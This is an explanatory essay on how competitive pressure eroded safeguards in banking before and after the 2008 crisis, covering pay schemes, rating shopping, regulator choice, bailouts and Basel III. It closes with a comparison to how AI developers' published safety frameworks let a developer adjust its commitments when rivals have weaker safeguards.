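The bank ended the scheme in early 2006 after its risk division, which checked the results every month, saw more defaults than expected and advised the managers to stop. The internal check worked, probably because the losses arrived within a year and the bank had kept all the loans. In the mortgage market, rising house prices delayed the losses, and many lenders sold their loans before any appeared.

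Agarwal and Ben-David studied one bank, and it changed its loan officers' duties and pay at the same time, so the change in pay may not explain the whole result. But because the bank was imitating its competitors, the study does show one way that looser lending can spread. A bank that copies its rivals' pay scheme may loosen its lending without deciding to, even if it doesn't copy their loan terms.

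Executive pay seems to have mattered less. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives had interests more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and perhaps worse. The chief executives generally kept their shares and lost a great deal of money. The owners of a highly leveraged bank can gain from a gamble that is bad for its creditors, so a large shareholding might encourage risk, but a chief executive who saw the crash coming would still have sold some shares first. Nyberg's commission similarly thought that pay had contributed to the Irish boom but was unlikely to have been its main cause, even though most of the banks rewarded growth with no effective adjustment for risk.

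Paying loan officers by loan volume can distort their judgment of borrowers, even when the chief executive has every reason to want good loans. A chief executive who believes the loans are good has no reason to look for the problem.

### How issuers chose among rating agencies

An investment bank arranging a mortgage bond or CDO could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous one. Economists call this rating shopping, and it can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

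Suppose the right size for a deal's AAA tranche is 75 percent of the pool, and two agencies each make an honest, independent estimate that is equally likely to be 70 or 80 percent. The issuer picks the higher one. The chance that at least one agency estimates 80 percent is three in four, so the published figure averages 77.5 percent (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 70). Investors could correct for this if they knew which agencies the issuer had approached, but before 2010 an issuer could pay a small fee to cancel an agency's contract and keep an unwelcome rating secret.

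Catering occurs when an agency relaxes its own standards to keep an issuer's business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) used data on 2,790 CDOs to test this explanation against rating shopping, in which issuers hide bad ratings. Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating, although investors had paid extra for tranches with both. If issuers had only hidden bad ratings, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer.

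Griffin and colleagues could see both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of how correlated defaults would be differed by 57 percent. When fed into the same model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA tranches that differed in size by about 10 percent. Yet the agencies usually gave AAA ratings to tranches of identical size.

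Moody's and S&P reached agreement by departing from their own models. When Moody's model supported 10 percent more AAA bonds than S&P's did, S&P allowed about 7 percent more than its own model supported. When S&P's model supported 10 percent more, Moody's allowed about 3.5 percent more than its own model did. The agencies later downgraded the adjusted deals more than others, which suggests that the adjustments had no good reason behind them, such as information the models left out.

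Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had managed to refuse just one questionable CDO. The banker went to another agency and got the two AAA ratings the deal needed. A separate group at S&P monitored CDOs after their sale and used less favourable assumptions. Griffin and Tang found that this group's estimates were more accurate, but that S&P seems to have ignored them.

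This is the best statistical evidence that competition weakened the rating agencies, one of the three checks, because each agency's adjustments depended on what its rival was willing to accept. But it explains only why each agency's ratings differed from its model's results, and doesn't cover mistakes that both models shared. If both agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, their ratings would have been too high even without competition.

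### Corporate bond ratings after Fitch gained market share

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied how corporate bond ratings changed as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and S&P. Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Because its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, they could compare industries while allowing for nationwide trends.

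Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose. An increase of 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade for roughly one company in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

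Rating shopping cannot easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so it had less reason to protect that reputation. Their argument is much like the one that a bank with a lower charter value takes more risk.

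Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. Fitch may have grown in industries where ratings would have been high anyway. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, a study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings rose after Fitch gained share but fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share.

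Even if Becker and Milbourn are right, their study has limited bearing on mortgage bonds, as they acknowledge. Fitch was a major rater of mortgage bonds and CDOs early on, so its arrival cannot explain why rating standards for these securities slipped in the years before the crisis.

### Choosing a regulator

An American bank could choose its main regulator by choosing its charter. National banks answered to the OCC, savings banks to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), and state-chartered banks to their state and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC and the OTS relied on fees from the banks they supervised. According to figures published after the crisis, the OCC drew 97 percent of its revenue from these fees. Either agency would therefore lose income if it drove a large bank to switch to another regulator's charter. *Neglect and Inaction*,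 by the campaign group Center for Responsible Lending, argued that both agencies had come to see banks as customers and hesitated to act against them for this reason.

Countrywide moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007, when subprime lenders were already failing, so the move cannot have caused the loosening of the previous years. It does show that a very large lender could change regulators in the middle of a crisis. The threat of leaving might have made regulators more lenient earlier, but one late move is little evidence of that.

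The OTS was also the main regulator of Washington Mutual. According to the Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008, including weak lending standards and high rates of exceptions and errors. The examiners reported these problems year after year, so the failure was in how the agency responded to their reports.

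Fear of losing fees is one possible reason, but the OTS's leaders also believed in leaving lenders alone. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *The Second S&L Scandal*, the agency had cut its staff by a quarter and encouraged lenders to evaluate their own compliance with consumer law. When people raised concerns about borrowers' ability to repay, its director, John Reich, warned against interfering with savings banks that had shown they could manage such loans through all kinds of economic cycles. Reich treated a record of good results as proof of skill, much as investors and rival banks did. By September 2006, the loss reserves of the banks the OTS supervised had fallen to less than a third of their historical average.

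### Strict and lenient supervisors of the same bank

A regulator may give banks better ratings because it is lenient or because its banks are safer. To separate these explanations, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used a legal rule under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered bank at fixed intervals. Because the timing does not depend on the bank's condition, differences between their ratings mostly reflect the supervisors.

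Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and state supervisors later partly reversed these downgrades. Under federal supervision, the same banks reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks failed more often and repaid less government aid where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones.

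The reasons are less certain. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the differences among states to the industry's influence over its regulators. Later versions instead gave most weight to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. They found no evidence that regulators' self-interest, including hopes of a job in the industry, explained the differences. Two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks, which supervise some of the same banks. CSBS, the association of state supervisors, sent them comments on the draft (CSBS 2012).

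The study shows that two regulators can apply the same rules very differently, so a bank can benefit from choosing its regulator. It does not cover the OCC or the OTS, which supervised many of the largest mortgage lenders, and it cannot show that banks changed charters to find a softer supervisor. Earlier research by Rosen and by Rezende, which Demyanyk and Loutskina discuss in their work on mortgage companies, found that some banks did.

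A banking group could also avoid strict supervision without changing its charter, by making its risky loans through another subsidiary. *Mortgage Companies and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Demyanyk and Loutskina, 2012) compared banks and mortgage companies with the same parent company. Regulators examined the banks closely and required them to hold capital even against loans they planned to sell. They only occasionally reviewed the mortgage companies, which had no capital requirement of their own and could delay recognising losses.

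Between 1999 and 2006, the mortgage companies lent to people with lower credit scores than the banks did, and their loans were larger relative to borrowers' incomes. These differences remained among prime loans alone and among loans sold privately to investors, so the mortgage companies' larger role in subprime lending does not explain them. Parent companies with little capital were also more likely to set up a mortgage company. When investors stopped buying mortgages in 2007, groups that had sold many loans through their banks suffered larger losses, but those that had sold many through mortgage companies did not.

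Demyanyk and Loutskina conclude that the existing rules could have prevented the decline in lending standards if regulators had applied them to every lender. Their comparison supports a more modest claim, that close supervision made a bank's loans safer than those of its sister company. If regulators had supervised the sister company as closely, the parent might have lost the business to an independent mortgage company, unless the same rules covered that company too. Strict rules also don't guarantee safer loans. In a study by Keys and colleagues, which Demyanyk and Loutskina discuss, heavily regulated banks sold investors worse subprime loans than lightly regulated mortgage companies did.

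### Whether the checks were overruled or equally mistaken

Supervision could fail without competition between regulators, as it did in Ireland, where banks had no other domestic regulator to move to. According to Nyberg's commission, the Irish regulator knew about many of the problems at Anglo and Irish Nationwide. It sent Anglo a long list of faults and raised both banks' minimum capital, but neither step made the banks much more prudent. The commission thought that because the regulator took no tougher action, outsiders may have assumed the two banks' methods were acceptable, which would have made other banks readier to copy them.

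Shared optimism explains much of this weakness. Most of the people the commission interviewed said they had seen no major problem, apart from a shortage of funding, until the end of 2007 at the earliest. Risk managers at one Irish bank tested its property loans that year against a fall of 30 to 60 percent in commercial property values and estimated losses of about €2 billion over three years. The bank thought its loans were well diversified, so it considered a fall of 15 to 30 percent, with losses of €250 million, more likely.

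S&P made larger adjustments when Moody's was more lenient, and the same banking group made riskier loans where supervision was weaker. Optimism does not explain these differences. In both cases, people responded to what a competitor or a regulator would allow. The evidence that growth drove out caution inside firms is weaker, because nobody has compared how often banks dismissed cautious managers with how often they dismissed others.

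The two explanations also overlap, because incentives can change what people believe. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked experienced loan officers from a commercial bank in India to judge loan applications under different pay schemes. Officers whose pay schemes were more lenient on bad loans rated the same applications as significantly less risky than officers on stricter schemes did. If bankers before 2008 reacted the same way, some who later said they had seen no danger were telling the truth, but might have seen it if their pay had depended less on growth.

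## Which firms survived the crash, and the rules that followed

A crash is a second round of selection, in which firms using the strategies that spread in good years may lose the most. In the hypothetical industry of careful and risky banks, one bad year removed every risky bank. The real crash removed a smaller share of them, because governments kept many risky banks open and helped stronger rivals buy others.

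### Bank shares before and after July 2007

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The credit crisis around the globe*, compared the share returns of 164 large banks in 32 countries from July 2007 to December 2008. They included only banks with more than $50 billion of assets and left out firms whose deposits were less than a fifth of their assets, such as Lehman Brothers. The average bank's shares lost 52 percent, but individual returns ranged from a loss of 99.5 percent to a gain of 29 percent, according to Todesco, in *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*.

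| | Quarter of banks that did worst in the crisis | Quarter that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in 2006 | 38.7% | 26.0% |
| Average return, July 2007 to December 2008 | −85.2% | −15.2% |

Excluding the first half of 2007, an investor who started with $100 would have ended with about $20 at the average returns in the first column and about $107 at those in the second.

The size of the reversal depends on the sample. An earlier draft, *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?* (Beltratti and Stulz, 2009), covered only 98 banks. Of these, the banks that later did worst had returned 33 percent in 2006, compared with 8 percent for those that later did best.

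The banks that did best had less leverage. In the draft, their equity was higher by 1.76 percent of assets, enough to lower a leverage ratio of 25 to about 17. Deposits funded 73 percent of their assets, compared with 53 percent at the worst-performing banks.

Banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had lower returns during the crisis. Beltratti and Stulz scored each board on 25 features that governance experts recommend, such as independence from management. In their draft, each extra point on this score was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower. The worst-performing quarter of banks scored 3 points higher than the best-performing quarter, which would account for about 15 percentage points of the 71-point gap in their returns.

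In *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis*, Beltratti and Stulz prefer the explanation that these boards took the risks that shareholders were rewarding at the time. Their banks suffered more than others in the month after Lehman's bankruptcy, when investors feared hidden losses. They should have suffered less if the boards were simply more open and had disclosed bad news sooner. Giving shareholders more control is therefore a doubtful remedy for this kind of risk.

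The published study found little relation between a country's banking rules and its banks' results, except that large banks did better in countries that restricted the businesses a bank could enter. Those banks had not looked safer before the crisis, so the restrictions may have helped by keeping them out of activities that happened to go wrong. The study measured regulators' legal powers, which are a poor guide to how firmly regulators used them.

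A bank's shareholders can lose most of their money without the bank changing how it works. NBER's *Bank Performance in 1998 Explains Performance during the Recent Crisis* (2011) summarises a study by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz of 347 American banks that had been through the 1998 crisis set off by Russia's default. For each percentage point of value a bank lost in 1998, it lost another 0.66 points a year in the later crisis. The pattern held even at banks that had since merged or changed leaders.

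The banks that did badly in both crises had more leverage, riskier funding and faster growth than others before each one. Their losses in 1998 evidently did not persuade them to change. The same economists' longer study, discussed earlier, found that many banks switched between fast and slow growth. Both findings can be true if a bank's funding and main businesses last longer than its periods of fast growth.

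### Three banks that held back

Hudson City, a New Jersey savings bank, made no subprime loans. Its average borrower made a 42 percent down payment, according to CBS News' *Hudson City Bancorp*. The bank raised $3.9 billion from investors in 2005. Some of them soon asked why it was avoiding mortgages with higher yields, and analysts complained that it was giving up profit.

Hudson City's assets still grew by nearly 85 percent between 2005 and the third quarter of 2008, when its profit was 64 percent higher than a year earlier. CBS News credited its steady funding from deposits, but figures in the same article suggest that deposits funded only about a third of its assets. Its 125 branches held an average of $138 million each, or about $17 billion in total, against $52 billion of assets.

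Hudson City had borrowed much of the rest for years ahead at fixed interest rates. When mortgage rates fell after the crisis, its borrowers could refinance, but the bank could not repay its own loans early without heavy penalties. Gandel (2012), in *Why New Jersey’s largest bank was forced to sell now*, reports that the bank lost $700 million in 2011. The following year it agreed to sell itself to M&T Bank for $3.7 billion, $500 million less than the stated value of its tangible assets minus its debts.

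Regulators took more than three years to approve M&T's purchase of Hudson City, according to American Banker's *M&T-Hudson City Deal Finally Approved by Regulators*. In the meantime, federal agencies accused Hudson City of avoiding neighbourhoods where most people were Black or Hispanic, and it settled for nearly $33 million. The Department of Justice's *Consent Order* concerns where the bank looked for borrowers. Hudson City could have required large down payments and checked incomes without avoiding those neighbourhoods.

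Toronto-Dominion (TD), a large Canadian bank, withdrew from much of its structured-products business in 2005, when it was one of the world's ten largest dealers in credit derivatives. Its chief executive, Ed Clark, thought the products were too risky. In IR Impact's *Outgoing TD Bank CEO Ed Clark on being an investor favorite* (2014), he recalled that the exit was expensive, that many investors disliked it and that a competitor called him stupid.

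How much profit TD gave up is less clear. American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree* describes the business as lucrative, but according to an internal memo quoted in GlobalCapital's *TD Set To Cutback Exotics*, TD was reducing its "less profitable and more complex activities". TD also kept a structured-credit business that traded with the bank's own money. In TD Bank Financial Group's *Annual Report 2005*, Clark called the short-term cost of the exit "regrettable" but reported a 15 percent rise in adjusted earnings. A bank doing this well elsewhere could more easily afford to leave a business its rivals were entering.

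By the end of 2013, TD was Canada's largest bank by assets. It had bought an American bank in 2008 and a car-finance company in 2011. TD's caution let it expand while others were shrinking, though its large Canadian retail business would have helped in any case.

JPMorgan pulled back much later. In October 2006, the department that collected its mortgage payments noticed that late payments on subprime loans were rising fast. Some competitors' loans were performing three times worse than JPMorgan's, according to Fortune's *How J.P. Morgan steered clear of the credit crunch* (2008). The heads of its investment bank also compared the fees from creating CDOs with the cost of insuring the AAA tranches they would have to keep, and found that the insurance would use up the fees. UBS and Citigroup could have made the same comparison before accumulating such tranches.

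JPMorgan sold more than $12 billion of subprime mortgages and fell from third to sixth place in bond underwriting between 2005 and 2007. Salmon's *How Jamie Dimon Manages Risk* quotes an executive who said the bank also lost structured-credit staff to hedge funds. Charles Prince of Citigroup had feared that his own bank would lose business and staff if it stayed out of buyout loans, and JPMorgan's experience shows that the fear was reasonable.

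From July 2007 to June 2008, JPMorgan lost $5 billion on CDOs and buyout loans, compared with $33 billion at Citigroup and $26 billion at Merrill Lynch. But JPMorgan still financed doubtful buyouts and expanded in very large mortgages as other banks were leaving that market, and its profit fell by 64 percent in 2008, as Fortune (2009) reported. It was nevertheless strong enough to buy Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual that year.

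These three cases may understate how much banks gave up by being cautious. JPMorgan left the market less than a year before it collapsed, so it lost only a few quarters of profit. A bank that left in 2002 would have had to justify its decision to investors for five years. Lists of survivors also omit banks that held back and lost their independence before the crash, as some Irish directors feared theirs would.

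### How rescues and takeovers softened the penalty

The crash punished some firms' owners and lenders much more than others'.

| Firm | What happened in 2008 | Owners | Lenders and depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | Went bankrupt | Lost everything | Lenders lost heavily |
| Washington Mutual | Regulators seized the bank and sold it to JPMorgan | Lost almost everything | Depositors lost nothing, but many bondholders did |
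| Bear Stearns | JPMorgan bought it with financing from the Federal Reserve | Got $10 a share, down from over $150 in early 2007 | Lost nothing |
| Citigroup | The government provided capital and guaranteed some assets | Kept shares worth a fraction of their old price | Lost nothing |

The lenders who had helped Bear Stearns and Citigroup take on leverage got their money back. Lenders who expect to be rescued like this have little reason to charge a highly leveraged bank more than a careful one. Leverage then stays cheap, and a bank that avoids it gives up profit without getting much cheaper funding.

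When a failing firm is taken over, its owners lose money, but its strategy may survive because the buyer gets the loans, the customers and many of the staff. Takeovers can also reward cautious buyers. JPMorgan got Washington Mutual's large branch network at a low price because it still had the capital to buy it. If JPMorgan had lost as much as Citigroup, it would probably have needed a rescue too.

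### Why banks might want to fail together

In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer built a theory on this difference between isolated and widespread failures. Healthy banks can buy a single failed bank, but when many banks fail at once, there are too few healthy buyers, and the regulator does better to rescue some of the failed ones. A bank therefore has a reason to take the same risks as its rivals. This incentive is strongest for small banks, because a very large bank can expect a rescue even if it fails alone.

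The chance to buy a failed rival cheaply gives banks a reason to avoid taking the same risks as each other. In an earlier version of the model, two banks choose different risks if the survivor's gain from such a purchase is worth more than the rescue they would get by failing together.

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reached a similar result for banks that rely on short-term debt. In their model, the government helps struggling banks mainly by cutting interest rates. A cut helps all borrowers, and part of its cost is the same however many banks it saves, so the government acts only when enough banks are in trouble.

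An invented example with ten banks shows how this changes a bank's choice. A careful bank earns $10 million a year. A risky bank has a 90 percent chance of earning $14 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $40 million, for an average of $8.6 million. If the government always covered the loss, the risky bank would average $12.6 million. A rescue costs the country $20 million regardless of how many banks it saves, and each failure would do $3 million of damage. The government will therefore let six banks fail, which does $18 million of damage, but will rescue seven, because their failure would do $21 million.

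The government would like to promise never to rescue any of the ten banks, but once seven are failing, breaking the promise is cheaper. A bank therefore earns more by taking risks if six others already do. If the other nine are careful, it should be careful too, because nobody would rescue it. The industry can settle with every bank careful or every bank risky, and no bank would gain by changing on its own in either case.

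Breaking up large banks would achieve nothing in Farhi and Tirole's model, because the government responds to the total amount of distress among banks. They recommend limiting short-term debt, especially at the institutions that governments are most tempted to save.

In these models a bank follows its rivals even if it does not envy their profits or fear losing customers to them. To an outsider, this looks just like copying successful firms. Farhi and Tirole illustrate the behaviour with Prince's remark about dancing, though he gave a different reason for it.

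As in Ireland, there is little evidence that bankers planned to fail together, and a rescue would have done little for shareholders who lost 85 percent. The theory is more convincing about funding, since Irish Life and Permanent did count on official support in its contingency plans.

### What the new rules require

After the crisis, regulators from the main financial centres agreed on standards called Basel III, which each country then put into its own law. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rules, including one for mortgages.

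**Capital.** A bank must now hold common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, equal to at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of normally 2.5 percent. A bank that dips into the buffer can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses. The old rule required total capital of 8 percent, but only 2 percent had to be common equity, and much of the rest did little to keep a troubled bank open. The largest banks must also meet a surcharge because their failure would do more damage.

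Risk weights can be wrong, as they were for AAA mortgage bonds, so Basel III also requires core capital of at least 3 percent of all assets, including some off-balance-sheet commitments. This limits those assets to about 33 times core capital. UBS would have failed this test in early 2009, even though its risk-weighted capital ratio looked strong. The largest American banks faced a stricter minimum of 5 percent, which limited them to 20 times core capital, until regulators agreed in 2025 to lower it to around 4 percent.

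The table compares the two approaches for a bank with $100 of each asset, using the 5 percent limit and treating all capital alike.

| Asset | Risk weight | Capital at 7% of weighted assets | Capital at 5% of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| Ordinary mortgages | 50% | $3.50 | $5.00 |
| Government bonds | 0% | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $10.50 | $15.00 |

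The bank must meet the higher requirement, $15. It could then exchange $64 of its government bonds for business loans without needing more capital. A leverage limit alone would thus encourage banks to replace safe assets with risky ones, while risk weights alone would let them accumulate assets that the rules wrongly treat as safe.

This is also the main argument for the recent change. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, says banks have used the extra room to hold more US government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Banks could also use some of that room for riskier assets, up to the limit set by the risk-weighted rule.

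In its annual **stress test**, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession, with high unemployment and falling property prices, and estimates what every large bank would lose over about two years. If a bank's capital would fall from 12 to 9 percent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer has to cover those 3 points plus a year of planned dividends. The minimum buffer is 2.5 points. A bank that earns high profits by risking rare but very large losses therefore has to hold capital against them in advance, although the test covers only the dangers that the Federal Reserve thinks of.

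**Loss-absorbing debt.** The largest banks must issue long-term bonds that regulators can cancel or turn into shares if the bank fails. Together with the bank's capital, these bonds must equal at least 18 percent of its risk-weighted assets. If a bank with $100 of assets, $6 of capital and $8 of such bonds loses $9, the owners lose their $6 and the bondholders lose $3. The remaining $5 of bonds becomes new capital, so the bank can stay open without public money or losses for depositors. Investors who expect this treatment should charge risky banks higher interest, a discipline that rescues had weakened.

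**Ability to repay.** Since January 2014, an American mortgage lender has had to check, using reliable records, that a borrower can probably afford the loan. The lender must consider the borrower's income, job, other debts and credit record, and must use the payment due after any low introductory rate ends. On the subprime loan described at the beginning, the payment would rise from $1,500 to $1,915 within three years. The lender would have to check that the borrower could afford $1,915, and could no longer count on a refinancing.

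Lenders get strong protection from lawsuits if they make a "qualified mortgage", which cannot have an interest-only period, a growing balance or a term of over 30 years. The ability-to-repay rule covers banks and mortgage companies alike, so careful lenders need not fear losing customers to rivals that skip the income check. But the rule does not require a down payment, so a borrower with a good income can still owe almost the full value of a house, and will owe more than it is worth if prices fall.

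### How well the rules have worked

Banks have much more capital than in 2007, and mortgages without proof of income have almost disappeared from ordinary home lending. It is harder to tell whether the rules would prevent another crisis, because American house prices have not fallen as far since the last one. Banks came through the 2020 recession, but that was a weak test because governments gave households and businesses so much support.

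Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' combined capital fell less in the June 2026 stress test than in any year since the tests were reformed in 2020. The banks may have been stronger, but a milder scenario or a more generous model would produce the same result.

*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 in September 2026 to average stress test results over two years and to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year. Averaging makes a bank's capital requirement steadier but slower to respond. If the estimated fall in a bank's capital rises from 3 points to 5, its requirement will at first reflect a fall of only 4. Public comment may correct mistakes in the models, but banks that know the models well can choose assets whose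 risks the models underestimate.

Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 exposed a different gap in the rules. The bank had invested depositors' money in government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Writing about Hudson City in 2012, Gandel had warned that many banks were buying bonds that would lose value if rates rose. The capital rules treated these bonds as very safe because the risk of default was tiny. The bank had also escaped some of the strictest rules because Congress had limited them mainly to larger banks in 2018.

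The government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on other banks. The same month, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse with state support. They cancelled Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds but did not use the much larger stock of debt it had issued to absorb losses in such an emergency. Lenders could reasonably conclude that governments will still step in when trouble threatens to spread, as Farhi and Tirole's model predicts.

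American regulators are now loosening some of the rules. In March 2026 they withdrew a 2023 proposal to raise capital requirements and issued a new one, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) says the new plan would reduce required capital by about 5 percent, whereas an earlier version might have raised it by 20 percent. On 1 December 2026 Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to adopt the rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). The Federal Reserve also plans to complete a revised surcharge for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

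### Lending outside the banks

Capital rules apply to banks, so a loan that is expensive for a bank to hold may still be profitable for another kind of lender. Independent mortgage companies made about 30 percent of American mortgages in the mid-2000s. By the early 2020s, non-bank companies made well over half. Stricter bank rules probably contributed to this, as did quick online applications and banks' wariness after the lawsuits that followed the crisis.

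Today's mortgage companies are less dangerous than New Century was, because they have to check that borrowers can repay and they sell most of their loans into pools guaranteed by Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or a federal agency. But many still depend on warehouse lines from banks, as New Century did. Much mortgage lending has moved from banks to these companies, which are subject to the ability-to-repay rule but not to the banks' capital rules and stress tests.

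Lending to businesses has moved too. Private credit funds collect money from investors such as pension funds and insurers and lend it directly to companies. By 2025 they managed well over $1 trillion. Their investors usually commit money for years, so most funds cannot suffer a run like a bank's, and many borrow little. In those respects, they may be safer holders of risky loans than banks are. However, their loans seldom trade, and the managers often estimate the loans' value themselves, so losses may again take a long time to appear.

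Banks also lend to these funds and to other non-bank lenders, so they still carry some of the risk. Tricolor, an American company that sold cars and made subprime car loans, went bankrupt in September 2025. It had borrowed through warehouse lines, and JPMorgan, one of its lenders, lost about $170 million. The loss was tiny for JPMorgan, but it came from the same kind of short-term lending that had funded subprime mortgage companies twenty years earlier.

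The new capital rules could bring some mortgages back to the banks. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that the rules would make home loans more profitable for banks, which had given that business low priority. Lenders that face stress tests and have stable deposits would then hold more mortgages, though with less capital behind each loan than banks must hold today.

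## Do AI developers loosen safeguards because rivals do?

Before releasing a new model, an AI developer has to decide how long to test it, which uses to block and how well to protect it from theft. This work takes staff, computing power and time, and a competitor may release something better in the meantime. The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the minimum tests and safeguards they require before they train or release a model. A framework resembles a bank's written lending policy, except that outsiders can read it and compare each version with the last.

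Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Developers who copy one another can therefore spread safeguards as well as weaken them.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all make some of their safeguards depend on what other developers do.

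| Date of version | Developer | What the framework says about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | It "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
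| February 2026 | Anthropic | It drops its promise to pause, and turns some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | It considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when judging whether a risk is acceptable |

Anthropic put its 2024 clause in a footnote, and many people took the promise in the main text to be binding. The May 2025 version said that if a model in training became too capable for the security around it, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is the company's name for a set of protections against theft and misuse.

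In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy to separate what it would do regardless of other developers from what it thought every developer should do. It kept the ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment, but security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive had earlier told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

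The policy also has an appendix about competitors. Two of its three commitments apply once a company has a model that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model and a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and will delay if it has to.
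- If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these covers the case where a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to hurry would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

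OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to the clause that lets the company adjust its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause's critics included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

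Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company considers other public models when deciding whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations", releasing one more probably adds little risk. The company can also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches or exceeds that of comparable models. The same version tightened other rules, including a security standard, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

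### The trouble with comparing risks to a rival's

An argument based only on the risk a model adds, which developers call marginal risk, can be correct for each company and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose 100 people want help making a dangerous weapon, and one company releases a model that would help them all. A second company can truthfully say that releasing its own model without safeguards would help almost no one new. But once both models are available, adding safeguards to only one would not reduce the danger, because the 100 people would use the other. Each company can therefore keep citing the other's weak safeguards to justify its own.

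Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If an argument of this kind plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The company must also publicly acknowledge when it thinks the total risk is high.

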